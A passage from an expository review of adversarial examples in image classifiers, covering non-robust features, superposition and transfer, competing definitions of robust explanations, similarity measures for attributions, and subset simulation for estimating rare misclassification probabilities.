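Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that such directions often contain useful information. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, meaning that it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an attacker makes the worst allowed perturbation to every input. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse its agreement with the label using allowed perturbations. For "cat", furriness might be a robust feature and a faint texture across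 the whole picture a non-robust one. Standard training aims only at accuracy, so it does not favour the fur over the texture for being robust.

To test this, they altered every image in a training set so that an ordinary network put it in a different class, then relabelled the image with that class. For example, a dog image altered imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a cat was labelled "cat". To a person, the whole dataset looks mislabelled. They then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled images.

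| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards a fixed wrong class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed version gives stronger evidence. If every altered dog is labeled "frog", a network that learns from visible shapes will call real dogs frogs and score close to zero. Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10, so the 43.7% must come from what the perturbations added. The random version gives weaker evidence because a perturbation can also slightly strengthen visible features of the new class. *Robust Feature Leakage* measured this effect with a simple classifier restricted to robust features. The classifier reached 23.5% after training on the random version, but only 6.81% after training on the fixed one.

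Later studies support the result. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and got 62.0% and 33.4%. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the test to five sets of medical images and reaches the conclusion in its title.

Critics have mostly questioned what the experiment means. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels on unperturbed images. He trained a network briefly, collected the 18,768 training images it got wrong, and kept its wrong answers as labels. A new network trained only on these reached 49.7% accuracy on the normal test set. Wallace concludes that the labels contain information about the network that produced them. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*,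 accept this but see it as their own point, since a network could not pass on a useful skill through useless features.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, created adversarial examples that exploit quirks of a single network and carry no general information about the classes. His attack pushed an image towards a wrong class for one network while keeping ten similar networks on the correct class, and it succeeded 98.6% of the time. When he repeated the fixed-class experiment with these images, the new network scored 2.5% on the normal test, compared with 23.7% for images from a standard attack.

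He also built a task with no non-robust features. The images were nearly all black or nearly all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple classifier could withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel. A large network was robust after its first pass through the data, but once it had trained long enough to memorise the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 altered its answer on almost every image.

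Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question how useful the hidden patterns are. They compared ordinary training with three methods that learn from unlabelled images, for example by filling in missing patches. On CIFAR-10, training on robust features preserved at least 79.1% of the accuracy that natural images gave with every method. With non-robust features, the worst method preserved only 30.7%. Li and colleagues call non-robust features shortcuts that suit one style of training. This weakens the claim that the patterns capture something deep about cats and dogs, but a classifier trained on labels can still depend on them.

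The patterns can also cause errors without an attacker. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which non-robust features mislead standard networks, while adversarially trained networks do better. Ilyas and colleagues point out that if a classifier relies on patterns that mean nothing to people, no explanation can be both faithful to the classifier and meaningful to a person. A map that highlights only a dog's ears may look sensible because it leaves out the other patterns the classifier used.

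### Many features in few neurons

Small effects can also add up inside a network. A layer of 20 neurons can hold only 20 features if each feature has its own direction at right angles to the others. It can hold more if the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. This works because most features are absent from any one image, but it causes interference. Suppose feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, a vector of length 1. Reading off feature j then gives

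aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ), summing over all other features i

The sum is a false signal from every active feature whose direction overlaps with vⱼ. Suppose "dog's ear" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 other features. An ordinary image might contain three of those features at full strength, giving a false signal of 0.3. The network can learn to ignore anything below 0.4, but an attacker who raises all 100 features by only 0.05 produces a false signal of 0.5.

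*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that very small networks become more vulnerable as superposition increases, but left open how far this explains the vulnerability of real networks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested whether superposition affects vulnerability and whether adversarial training affects superposition. They trained 30 small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. A network stores more features when each one appears less often, so they could control the amount of superposition by changing how often features appeared. In one version of the test, the correlation between vulnerability and the number of features per hidden unit was about 0.99. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports a more than threefold increase in vulnerability as superposition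 forms. Gorton and Lewis also found that adversarial training made their networks store fewer features and, in one pair of networks they compared, halved the average overlap between features.

They then turned to ResNet18, a standard image classifier, where they could not measure superposition directly. Instead, they trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild a layer's activity from a few features. More superposition should make this harder. The autoencoders rebuilt the activity more accurately for versions of ResNet18 that had been adversarially trained, and more accurately still when the training used larger perturbations. Adversarial examples also activated more features than ordinary images. In the last layer examined, the average number of active features rose from 126 to 351 under a repeated-step attack, but only to 128 under a one-step attack.

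This evidence is indirect because adversarial training also changes a network in many other ways, and one of those changes might make its activity easier to rebuild. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they can't say how much of a real network's vulnerability comes from superposition.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues controlled superposition more directly. In their toy task, the correct class is the one with the most total evidence, so they could compute the true class after any perturbation. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the true class. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and their directions closely matched those the researchers had calculated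 from the overlaps between features.

Stevinson and colleagues also inserted a narrow layer just before the output of image classifiers. In a CIFAR-10 classifier with a two-dimensional layer, the overlaps between classes predicted how an attack that changed the output from "truck" to "car" would shift the scores for "horse" and "ship". Across attacks, the correlation between predicted and actual shifts was 0.89. It fell to 0.16 with a ten-dimensional layer, where each of the ten classes could have its own direction, yet attacks still succeeded. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but isn't necessary for them.

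### Why adversarial examples work on other classifiers

An adversarial example made for one classifier often fools another, even one with a different design or different training images, which researchers call transfer. In Nakkiran's tests on CIFAR-10, a standard attack with a budget of 8/255 also made a second, separately trained network predict the attacker's chosen class 52.1% of the time. Adversarial examples that he designed to exploit one network's quirks did so 0.8% of the time.

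If adversarial examples lay in randomly scattered pockets, few should transfer between networks, since each round of training should leave the pockets in different places. The linear account predicts transfer if classifiers trained for the same task learn similar weights, because changes with the same signs then work against all of them. Non-robust features explain transfer more specifically. They are patterns in the data, so networks trained on similar data learn many of the same ones. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network designs on relabelled images made with a network called ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Engstrom and colleagues add that Nakkiran's examples fit the same trend, because they don't transfer and networks don't learn from them.

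Superposition predicts that attacks will transfer between two networks when they arrange their features alike. Stevinson and colleagues varied how often features occurred together in their toy data. When features occurred independently, each network arranged them differently and only 5% of attacks transferred. When features occurred in linked pairs, 33% transferred. When links ran through all the features, nearly every network learned the same arrangement and 98% transferred. Within each condition, the networks learned the same task from the same kind of data, so similar data alone does not guarantee transfer.

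### Which explanations can be true together

Most of these explanations are compatible. The product ε × m × n describes how a perturbation's effect adds up, and the tilted boundary describes the same sensitivity geometrically. Overfitting, non-robust features and superposition are possible reasons for that sensitivity, and one network can have all three. Engstrom and colleagues say they never meant to deny that some adversarial examples are bugs. They argue only that fixing those bugs would not remove the rest.

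Crawford and colleagues estimated how common such bugs are. For each successful adversarial example, they checked whether four other networks, trained the same way from different random starting points, also responded to the perturbation. They scored the response from 0 (no change) to about 1 (a change as large as the usual difference between images of the two classes). They treated examples with scores near 0 as bugs of the attacked network. The table gives the share of successful adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.1.

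| Perturbation budget | Standard training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

For a standard network, then, bugs dominate at the smallest budget and almost vanish at the usual 8/255. They are also fragile: when Crawford and colleagues deliberately made examples that didn't transfer, slight random crops, rotations and colour changes returned about 86% of them to the correct class, whereas ordinary adversarial examples kept the attacker's class about 95% of the time.

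Sharpness-aware training avoids sharp dips in the loss by looking for parameters whose loss stays low when they shift slightly. It removed many of the bugs, but the average perturbation needed to alter patterns that other networks also used stayed at 0.013 per value. Adversarial training raised that average to 0.051. Bugs therefore seem to come from sharp curvature, which can also disturb explanations, and the shared patterns from some other source.

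In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) connects those patterns with superposition. He gave small networks 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, with the weak ones representing non-robust features. Adversarial training made the networks drop exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity he tried, even where standard training kept all 100. With fewer features to store, the networks had less superposition. But the set-up makes this outcome likely, because the perturbation budget was several times larger than a weak feature's value. The networks also reconstructed their inputs rather than classifying them.

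Crawford and colleagues' measure can't show whether non-robust features or superposition matters more in real classifiers. It counts a response from other networks as a sign of a pattern in the data, but Stevinson and colleagues showed that networks can also share a weakness because they arrange their features in similar ways. Their toy task separates the two explanations most clearly so far, because its inputs contained no hidden patterns and adversarial examples appeared only when the network had too few dimensions for its classes.

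## What does it mean to call an explanation robust?

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "dog", and a feature attribution marks the ears as the reason. Someone who calls this explanation robust could mean any of four things:

- Almost no picture in the neighbourhood gets a different class, so the label holds wherever people take the explanation to hold.
- Nearby pictures that keep the label "dog" also get an explanation that marks the ears.
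- A nearby picture that gets the label "cat" gets a clearly different explanation.
- Other explanation methods also mark the ears on the original picture.

An explanation can pass any one of these tests and fail the rest. Whether an input has adversarial examples nearby, for instance, depends only on the classifier, so the explanation may still vary wildly around an input that has none. Mishra, Dutta and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations*, found that researchers had no agreed meaning for "robustness" and used "sensitivity" and "stability" for overlapping ideas. Some researchers also call an explanation robust if it survives retraining the classifier or changing the explanation method's settings, whereas adversarial examples involve changes only to the input.

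### Which of the two changes

*SoK* (Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024), a survey of attacks on explanations, sorts the attacks by how they affect the predicted class and the explanation.

| | Explanation stays nearly the same | Explanation becomes clearly different |
|---|---|---|
| **Class stays the same** | No successful attack | Changed explanation |
| **Class changes** | Preserved explanation | Both change (a "dual" attack) |

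A changed explanation can lead a doctor to look at the wrong part of a scan even when the diagnosis is right. If an adversarial example changes the prediction but not the explanation, the familiar-looking map hides the attack. In a dual attack, the attacker may also choose the new explanation, for example to make the wrong class look plausible. A catalogue of evaluation methods by DFKI, a German AI research centre, describes two ways to score such attacks: by how far they move the explanation or the prediction on average, and by the share that pass a preset threshold.

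Some definitions cover more than one cell. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) call an explanation method robust if no adversarial perturbation can decouple the explanation from the prediction. This rules out attacks that change only the explanation as well as attacks that change only the prediction.

### Restrictions and constraints

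Noppel and Wressnegger build exact definitions from restrictions, which select the pairs of inputs that count, and a constraint, which limits how far the two explanations in a pair may differ. E(x) denotes the explanation at x, h(x) denotes the class, and d denotes a distance between explanations.

| Part | Name | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Nearby inputs | ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε |
| Restriction | Same class | h(x′) = h(x) |
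| Constraint | Equality | E(x′) = E(x) |
| Constraint | Bounded difference | d(E(x′), E(x)) ≤ τ |
| Constraint | Lipschitz bound | d(E(x′), E(x)) ≤ K · ‖x′ − x‖ |

An explanation method is robust in a given sense if every pair that meets the restrictions also meets the constraint. We can require this of all pairs, or only of pairs that include one particular input. Noppel and Wressnegger also allow multiplying one explanation by a positive number before the comparison, so that only relative importance counts, but the examples below leave this out. The same-class restriction is there because "Why is this a cat?" may deserve a different answer from "Why is this a dog?"

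The Lipschitz bound limits how fast an explanation can change as the input changes. For the earlier classifier with the score 3a − 2b, the integrated gradients with baseline (0, 0) are (3a, −2b). Changing a by 0.01 changes this explanation by 0.03, and no other input change of the same size changes it more, so the bound holds with K = 3 under the L2 norm. The plain gradient is (3, −2) everywhere, so its K is 0.

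Two inputs that share a class may still not be similar enough for a fair test. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Robustness* that the classifier's score for that class should also be nearly the same, because otherwise the test attributes the classifier's fragility to the explanation method. For one image, they found that random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel changed the class about half the time, and noise of up to 0.06 changed it 85% of the time. Noise that faint rarely changes a class, so this image presumably lay very close to a decision boundary. Their measure averages the change in the explanation over inputs that are close in both pixels and score. It isolates the explanation method well, but it leaves out adversarial examples, the inputs most likely to mislead someone who relies on the explanation.

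### Which notions imply which

Each of the three constraints can be combined with either restriction, both or neither, which gives twelve notions of robustness. Dropping a restriction makes a notion stricter, since more pairs must then satisfy the constraint. Equality implies the other two constraints, because a difference of zero is within any limit.

If an explanation method satisfies a Lipschitz bound with constant K, its explanations for inputs within ε of each other differ by at most τ = Kε. With K = 10 and a perturbation budget of 0.05, no explanation in the neighbourhood can differ from the original by more than 0.5. A bounded difference does not imply a Lipschitz bound, however. An explanation that flips abruptly between two maps 0.4 apart always stays within a limit of 0.5, but no finite K is enough, because inputs on either side of the flip can be arbitrarily close together. Inputs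 0.001 apart would need K = 400, and inputs 0.0001 apart would need K = 4,000.

If pixel values can vary continuously, requiring equal explanations within every neighbourhood forces a method to give every possible image the same explanation. This is because a chain of tiny steps connects any image to any other, and no step may change the explanation. Chaining also extends a Lipschitz bound from nearby inputs to all inputs, but it doesn't extend a bounded difference, because many small differences can add up to a large one. Requiring equality only between neighbours of the same class can break the chain, since the "dog" images may form several separate regions, each with its own explanation.

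Noppel and Wressnegger set aside three of the twelve notions of robustness as too strict to be relevant: equality for all inputs, a bounded difference for all inputs, and equality for all inputs of the same class. The last allows only one explanation per class, so every dog would get the same map wherever it stood in the picture. A method that ignores the classifier and always returns the same map satisfies all twelve notions. A constant explanation can still be correct, as the gradient (3, −2) is for the score 3a − 2b. None of the twelve notions distinguishes this accurate constant from one that ignores the classifier, so a claim of robustness is worth little without separate evidence of faithfulness, meaning that the explanation accurately reflects what the classifier relied on.

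### One name for several notions

Noppel and Wressnegger also found that researchers use the same name for different notions. Wang and colleagues use "attributional robustness" for a Lipschitz bound, whereas Ivankay and colleagues use it for a bound on how much explanations differ among nearby inputs of the same class. An explanation can meet either definition and fail the other. The explanation that flips between two maps 0.4 apart fails the Lipschitz definition but meets the other with τ = 0.5. An explanation that changes smoothly with K = 20 meets its Lipschitz bound, but it can move by as much as 1 when the input changes by 0.05, twice what the other definition allows.

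Published scores vary in the same way. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, collect the formulas in use. Three common ones are:

- max-sensitivity = max d(E(x′), E(x)), over all x′ in the neighbourhood
- local stability = max d(E(x′), E(x)) / ‖x′ − x‖, over the same x′
- average sensitivity = the mean of d(E(x′), E(x)), for x′ drawn at random in a stated way

Max-sensitivity is the smallest τ that satisfies the bounded difference around x, and local stability is the smallest K that satisfies the Lipschitz bound there. Both measure worst-case robustness. Average sensitivity can be close to zero even when max-sensitivity is large. If one neighbour in a million gets an unrelated explanation, the average barely changes, but finding that neighbour is enough for an attacker to succeed.

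### Staying put and moving with the class

None of the twelve notions protects against an attack that changes the predicted class but preserves the explanation, because they all limit how much an explanation may change and none requires it to change when the class does. Noppel and Wressnegger conclude that enforcing any of them helps such an attacker. Subhash and colleagues raise the same problem about Lipschitz bounds, which make explanations insensitive even to the small perturbations that change the prediction.

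A definition of robustness cannot require the explanation to move by at least some fixed amount, say 0.2, whenever the class changes and also impose a Lipschitz bound across classes. Two inputs on opposite sides of the decision boundary can be 0.0001 apart, and with K = 10 their explanations can then differ by at most 0.001. The requirements are compatible only if the Lipschitz bound applies within a class, so that the explanation can jump at the boundary. Even then, a rule that forces large changes suits a dual attacker who wants the explanation to change as much as possible, as Noppel and Wressnegger point out.

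Whether an explanation changes at the boundary can also depend on a minor design choice. If the score for "yes" is 3a − 2b, its gradient is (3, −2) on both sides. If the method instead explains the winning class's lead, the gradient becomes (−3, 2) on the "no" side. But if it displays only the size of each gradient component, as Simonyan and colleagues' maps do, the user sees (3, 2) on both sides and can't tell from the explanation that the class has changed.

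### How similar are two explanations?

Apart from strict equality, every notion above needs a way to measure how much two explanations differ. For attributions with scores aᵢ and bᵢ and averages ā and b̄, the Pearson correlation is

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²)

Pearson's correlation between two explanations is 1 when their scores rise and fall together in exact proportion, about 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when they are exact opposites. Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to the ranks of the features instead of their scores. Structural similarity (SSIM), the formula used earlier to compare images, can also compare two heat maps. The top-k overlap is the number of features that appear among the k most important in both explanations, divided by k.

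These measures can disagree completely. The table compares an explanation, whose six scores add up to 1, with three altered versions of it. SSIM is computed on the six scores as a single patch, with the usual constant c₂ of 0.0009.

| Explanation | Scores of features 1 to 6 | Pearson | Spearman | SSIM | Top-3 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60, 0.10, 0.09, 0.08, 0.07, 0.06 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
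| Minor features reordered | 0.60, 0.06, 0.07, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10 | 0.99 | −0.14 | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Main weight on feature 3 | 0.10, 0.09, 0.60, 0.08, 0.07, 0.06 | −0.13 | 0.83 | −0.11 | 1 |
| Differences flattened | 0.21, 0.16, 0.159, 0.158, 0.157, 0.156 | 1 | 1 | 0.22 | 1 |

Reordering the minor features barely changes Pearson correlation and SSIM, but it changes the rank-based measures a lot. Kiourti and colleagues cite this kind of unfair penalty as a known weakness of ranking measures. Moving the main weight to feature 3 changes what most people would call the reason for the decision, yet the top-3 overlap stays perfect. Flattening keeps the pattern but makes all six features look almost equally important, and only SSIM detects it. The same attack, with the same inputs and explanations, can therefore count as a success or a failure depending on the measure.

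The right measure depends on how people read the explanation. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Of the 25, 21 relied on the set of top features, typically the top five to ten, 19 cared about the direction of each feature's effect, and 18 cared about the order of the top features. All but one said that raw scores from different methods are not directly comparable. Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into several measures. One of them, rank agreement, counts a top feature only if it has the same position in both explanations. For the explanation in the table with its main weight on feature 3, rank agreement over the top three features would be 0.

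### When different methods agree

Comparing explanations from two methods is another check, and it needs no perturbation. If LIME and integrated gradients both mark the ears, it seems less likely that the ears are an artefact of one method. But 84% of the data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed had often run into disagreement between methods. In a follow-up survey of 24 data scientists, 86% of the answers about how to resolve such disagreement amounted to either an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or not knowing.

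Warnecke and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four neural networks used in computer security and found that the methods' top features differed considerably. On a network that detects vulnerabilities in source code, all six picked different top-10 features. In one snippet with an error that let it write past the end of a block of memory, integrated gradients highlighted the command that fills an array with characters. LIME marked that command as evidence against a vulnerability and highlighted a later one, which copies the data.

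Disagreement does not prove that either method is wrong. On the function min(x₁, x₂), integrated gradients and the Shapley value gave different answers because they divide credit by different rules. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) therefore compares only methods with the same explanatory goal.

Agreement doesn't prove that the methods are right, either. Two methods that traced the outlines in a picture would agree on every picture, whatever the classifier did. To catch this, Schuster and Boge also require the methods to give different explanations for clearly different cases. They cite an experiment that compared maps from trained networks with maps from networks of the same design whose parameters were random. Many of the maps were very similar, so they can't have depended much on what the trained networks had learned. Closely related methods can also share a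 weakness. Noppel and Wressnegger report that attacks on one explanation method sometimes work on others in the same family, so agreement between two gradient-based methods is weaker evidence than agreement between a gradient-based method and LIME.

Schuster and Boge argue that agreement between explanation methods is informative only if each method is itself consistent, giving similar explanations for similar cases and distinct explanations for distinct cases. A case includes the classifier's output as well as the input, so an image and its adversarial example can count as distinct although they look the same. A method that meets only the first requirement may conceal an adversarial example by explaining it like the original. If a method meets only the second, its explanations may change erratically in response to harmless noise and make the classifier look more fragile than it is.

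This is a good way to combine the two aims that conflict under a plain Lipschitz bound. But the proposal is purely conceptual and leaves every tolerance to the context, so it can't settle whether a particular method is robust until someone decides how similar is similar enough. Schuster and Boge also accept that a consistent explanation can be wrong.

### Does an explanation claim anything about nearby inputs?

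Read literally, a gradient map describes the classifier only at a single image. The map is still accurate if a nearly identical image gets a different class or a different map, so on this reading a lack of robustness is not a fault in the explanation.

People rarely treat an explanation as applying only to the exact input it explains. A rejected loan applicant who learns that £2,000 more income would have been enough may take a year to reach that income, and by then some of their other details will have changed slightly. The advice is useful only if it still holds for the changed application.

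In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask when such inferences are justified. They start with every function that the recipient considers possible. The prediction at x rules out functions with a different output there, and the explanation rules out functions that would have received a different explanation. They call the explanation informative if it narrows down what the function could output on other inputs. More exactly, for a random sample of inputs, there must be a positive probability that adding the explanation rules out some combination of outputs that the prediction alone allows.

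If a function is known to be linear, its prediction and gradient at one point determine it everywhere. This no longer holds if the function is only close to linear. The function f(x) = x has a slope of 1. Adding 0.001 · sin(10,000x) never changes the output by more than 0.001, but it raises the slope at zero to 11, and subtracting the same term lowers it to −9. Günther and colleagues prove that someone who knows only that a function stays within some small distance of a linear one learns nothing from its gradient about its outputs elsewhere.

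Limiting the size of the gradient does not help, because it can still swing from one value to another over an arbitrarily short distance. The gradient does become informative if its rate of change is limited as well:

‖∇f(x′) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ β · ‖x′ − x‖

A Lipschitz bound on a gradient explanation limits how quickly the gradient can change as the input changes. Slowly changing explanations are useful because a recipient who knows the bound can use the gradient at one input to draw conclusions about nearby inputs.

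The bound also shows how far those conclusions reach. Within an L2 distance r, the score can differ from its straight-line approximation by at most ½βr². The class therefore can't change as long as

‖∇f(x)‖ · r + ½βr² < margin

In the two-feature example, the margin was 0.3 and the gradient (3, −2) has length 3.61. If the score is exactly linear, β is 0 and the class can't change within a radius of 0.083. With β = 20 the guaranteed radius is 0.070, and with β = 20,000 it is only 0.005. The gradient is informative in all three cases, so calling a gradient informative doesn't guarantee that the class stays the same over a neighbourhood of useful size.

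Other methods follow a similar pattern. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees (chains of yes-or-no questions about the features) that can be arbitrarily deep, but informative when their depth is limited. Generating more explanations doesn't solve the problem, because a sufficiently flexible function can match any finite number of them and still behave arbitrarily elsewhere.

Counterfactuals are a partial exception. If a counterfactual is the closest input with a different class, every closer input has the original class, so there are no adversarial examples within that distance, however complicated the classifier is. In practice, programs find counterfactuals by heuristic search, which may miss a closer one. Unless a counterfactual is known to be the closest, it shows only the class of one other input.

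Ulrike von Luxburg, who co-wrote the paper, is due to present this argument at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2026. In her abstract (NeurIPS, 2026), she questions the use of such explanations to meet legal requirements when the model is complex, and mentions the European AI Act. She proposes adding concrete, valid interpretations to the explanations.

The argument's standard is demanding because only conclusions that follow with certainty count. An engineer who has checked thousands of similar inputs and found that the gradient almost always changes slowly can reasonably expect the same of the next one. Günther and colleagues leave such probable conclusions to future work, and their results so far cover only data in tables. According to the title of the talk, informative explanations exist only for simple functions, which is a little stronger than what they prove. A gradient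 is informative if the recipient knows that it is stable around the input, even if the function is complicated elsewhere.

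## How likely are adversarial examples near an input, and how is this estimated?

Engineers can rarely prove that an explanation holds at every nearby input, but they can often estimate the share of nearby inputs where it fails. For an ordinary classifier of handwritten digits, one estimate is that about 3 in 100 billion randomly altered copies of a typical digit are misclassified. Testing random copies and counting the errors would take too many trials to measure so small a share, so the estimate comes from subset simulation, a method that reliability engineers use for very rare failures.

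### Three probabilities

Take an input x that the classifier labels correctly, a neighbourhood around it, and a distribution q, which is a rule for drawing altered inputs x′ from the neighbourhood. The usual choice is the uniform distribution, which makes every input in the neighbourhood equally likely. The first probability is

P(misclassified) = Pr[h(x′) ≠ h(x)], for x′ drawn from q

Under the uniform distribution, this probability is the share of the neighbourhood that adversarial examples occupy. Probabilistic robustness is 1 minus that probability. Worst-case robustness is cruder, equal to 1 if the neighbourhood contains no adversarial examples and 0 otherwise.

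Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *SAFARI*, define matching probabilities for explanations. Write r for the Pearson correlation between the explanations of x and x′:

P(changed explanation) = Pr[h(x′) = h(x) and r < 0.4]

P(preserved explanation) = Pr[h(x′) ≠ h(x) and r > 0.6]

The cut-offs come from a rule of thumb for interpreting correlations, and values between 0.4 and 0.6 count as undecided. An explanation counts as preserved only if the input is misclassified, so the probability of a preserved explanation cannot exceed P(misclassified).

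Many users only need to know that the probability of an adversarial example near an input is below some tolerance. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes training that aims to keep an input correctly classified under all but a share ρ of perturbations. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) argues, however, that no finite sample can verify such a condition. A sample can only support it at some level of confidence.

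### Why plain sampling fails

Plain sampling estimates the failure rate by drawing N altered inputs and dividing the number of failures by N. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ᴺ, or about e^(−pN), which is 5% when pN = 3. After N samples without a failure, we can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below 3/N. For a million samples, that limit is 3 in a million, which is 100,000 times the rate for the digit classifier. At that classifier's rate, only about one in 35,000 batches of a million samples would contain a failure.

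Estimating the rate of adversarial examples takes even more samples than bounding it. To estimate a rate p with a relative error of δ, plain sampling needs about 1/(pδ²) samples. For a rate of 3 in 100 billion and an error of 20%, this is more than 800 billion samples.

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, showed that plain sampling can give wrong answers, using a problem where the right answers were known. Their network used six input variables to predict whether two cars would collide. Exact methods had already determined, for 500 test cases, whether any input could make the network break a given rule, and in 172 cases one could. Plain sampling with 10 billion inputs per case found no violation in 8 of the 172, so those 8 would have been wrongly judged safe. The paper's own method found a violation in all 172 and none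 in the other 328. A typical run took 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling.

### How subset simulation works

That method was multi-level splitting, which dates from 1951, and Webb and colleagues were the first to use it to measure the robustness of classifiers. Huang and colleagues use essentially the same procedure under the name subset simulation. It reaches a rare event through a series of common ones. If F₁, F₂, … Fₘ are nested events, each containing the next, and the last is the failure F, then

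P(F) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × … × P(Fₘ given Fₘ₋₁)

For misclassification, the events might be "the margin is below 8", "the margin is below 6", and so on down to "the margin is below 0", where the class changes. The procedure chooses these thresholds as it goes:

1. Draw 1,000 inputs from q and compute the margin of each.
2. Set the first threshold so that the 100 inputs with the smallest margins pass. The pass rate is 0.1.
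3. Copy these 100 at random until there are 1,000 again, then move every copy by a Markov chain, a random walk in which each step depends only on the current position. Each step proposes a small random change. If q is uniform, the walk accepts the change when the new input is still in the neighbourhood and still below the threshold, and otherwise stays where it is.
4. Set the next threshold at the lowest tenth of the new margins, and repeat.
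5. When at least a tenth of the inputs have a margin below zero, stop and record their exact share. Multiply all the pass rates together.

The random walks are needed because 900 exact copies would add no information. After enough steps, the copies spread over the whole region that passes the current threshold, and a new tenth of them will have even smaller margins. Huang and colleagues use 250 steps. If ten levels each have a pass rate of 0.1 and 28.5% of the inputs at the eleventh are misclassified, the estimate is 0.1¹⁰ × 0.285, or about 3 in 100 billion.

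To find inputs whose explanation changes but whose class does not, the method lowers the correlation level by level towards 0.4 and rejects any input whose class changes. Finding misclassified inputs whose explanation is preserved takes two stages. The first lowers the margin to zero, as above, and the second starts from the resulting misclassified inputs and raises the correlation above 0.6.

If the neighbourhood contained no adversarial examples, the thresholds would keep falling without reaching zero. Webb and colleagues therefore stop once the running product falls below a chosen floor and report a probability of zero. A positive result proves that adversarial examples exist, because the method has found some, but a zero means only that the method estimates the probability to be below the floor. Ruling out adversarial examples completely requires a verifier, a program that proves that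 a region contains none.

### How many samples it saves

At each level, the relative error depends on a common event, so it stays small. If the levels were independent, the total would be

δ² ≈ Σ (1 − Pᵢ) / (Pᵢ N), summing over the levels

where Pᵢ is the pass rate at level i and N the number of inputs per level. A pass rate of 0.1 adds 9/N. Making the failure ten times rarer adds one more level, whereas plain sampling would need ten times as many samples. Huang and colleagues calculated how many samples each method needs for the same error, averaging over ten images from each of three datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a set of celebrity faces.

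| Dataset | Failure | Probability | Subset simulation | Plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Changed explanation | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 15,000 | 11.3 million |
| MNIST | Preserved explanation | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 27,500 | 1.34 trillion |
| CIFAR-10 | Changed explanation | 0.45 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| CIFAR-10 | Preserved explanation | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 40,000 | 7.2 × 10¹⁵ |
| CelebA | Changed explanation | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 35,000 | 9.3 × 10¹⁴ |
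| CelebA | Preserved explanation | 2 × 10⁻³¹ | 80,000 | 4.7 × 10³¹ |

The comparison understates the computation subset simulation needs, because it leaves out the steps of the random walks. The 27,500 samples correspond to 11 levels of 2,500, and ten of those levels need random walks. At 250 steps per walk, subset simulation evaluates the classifier and the explanation method about 6 million times, which is still about 200,000 times fewer than 1.34 trillion. When failures are common, as with changed explanations on CIFAR-10, subset simulation has no advantage.

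The error formula also assumes that where each walk ends is independent of where it started. In an image with thousands of pixel values, most proposed steps may be rejected, leaving many near-identical copies and a larger error than the formula gives. The method can also miss adversarial examples in an isolated region if the margin does not shrink toward that region.

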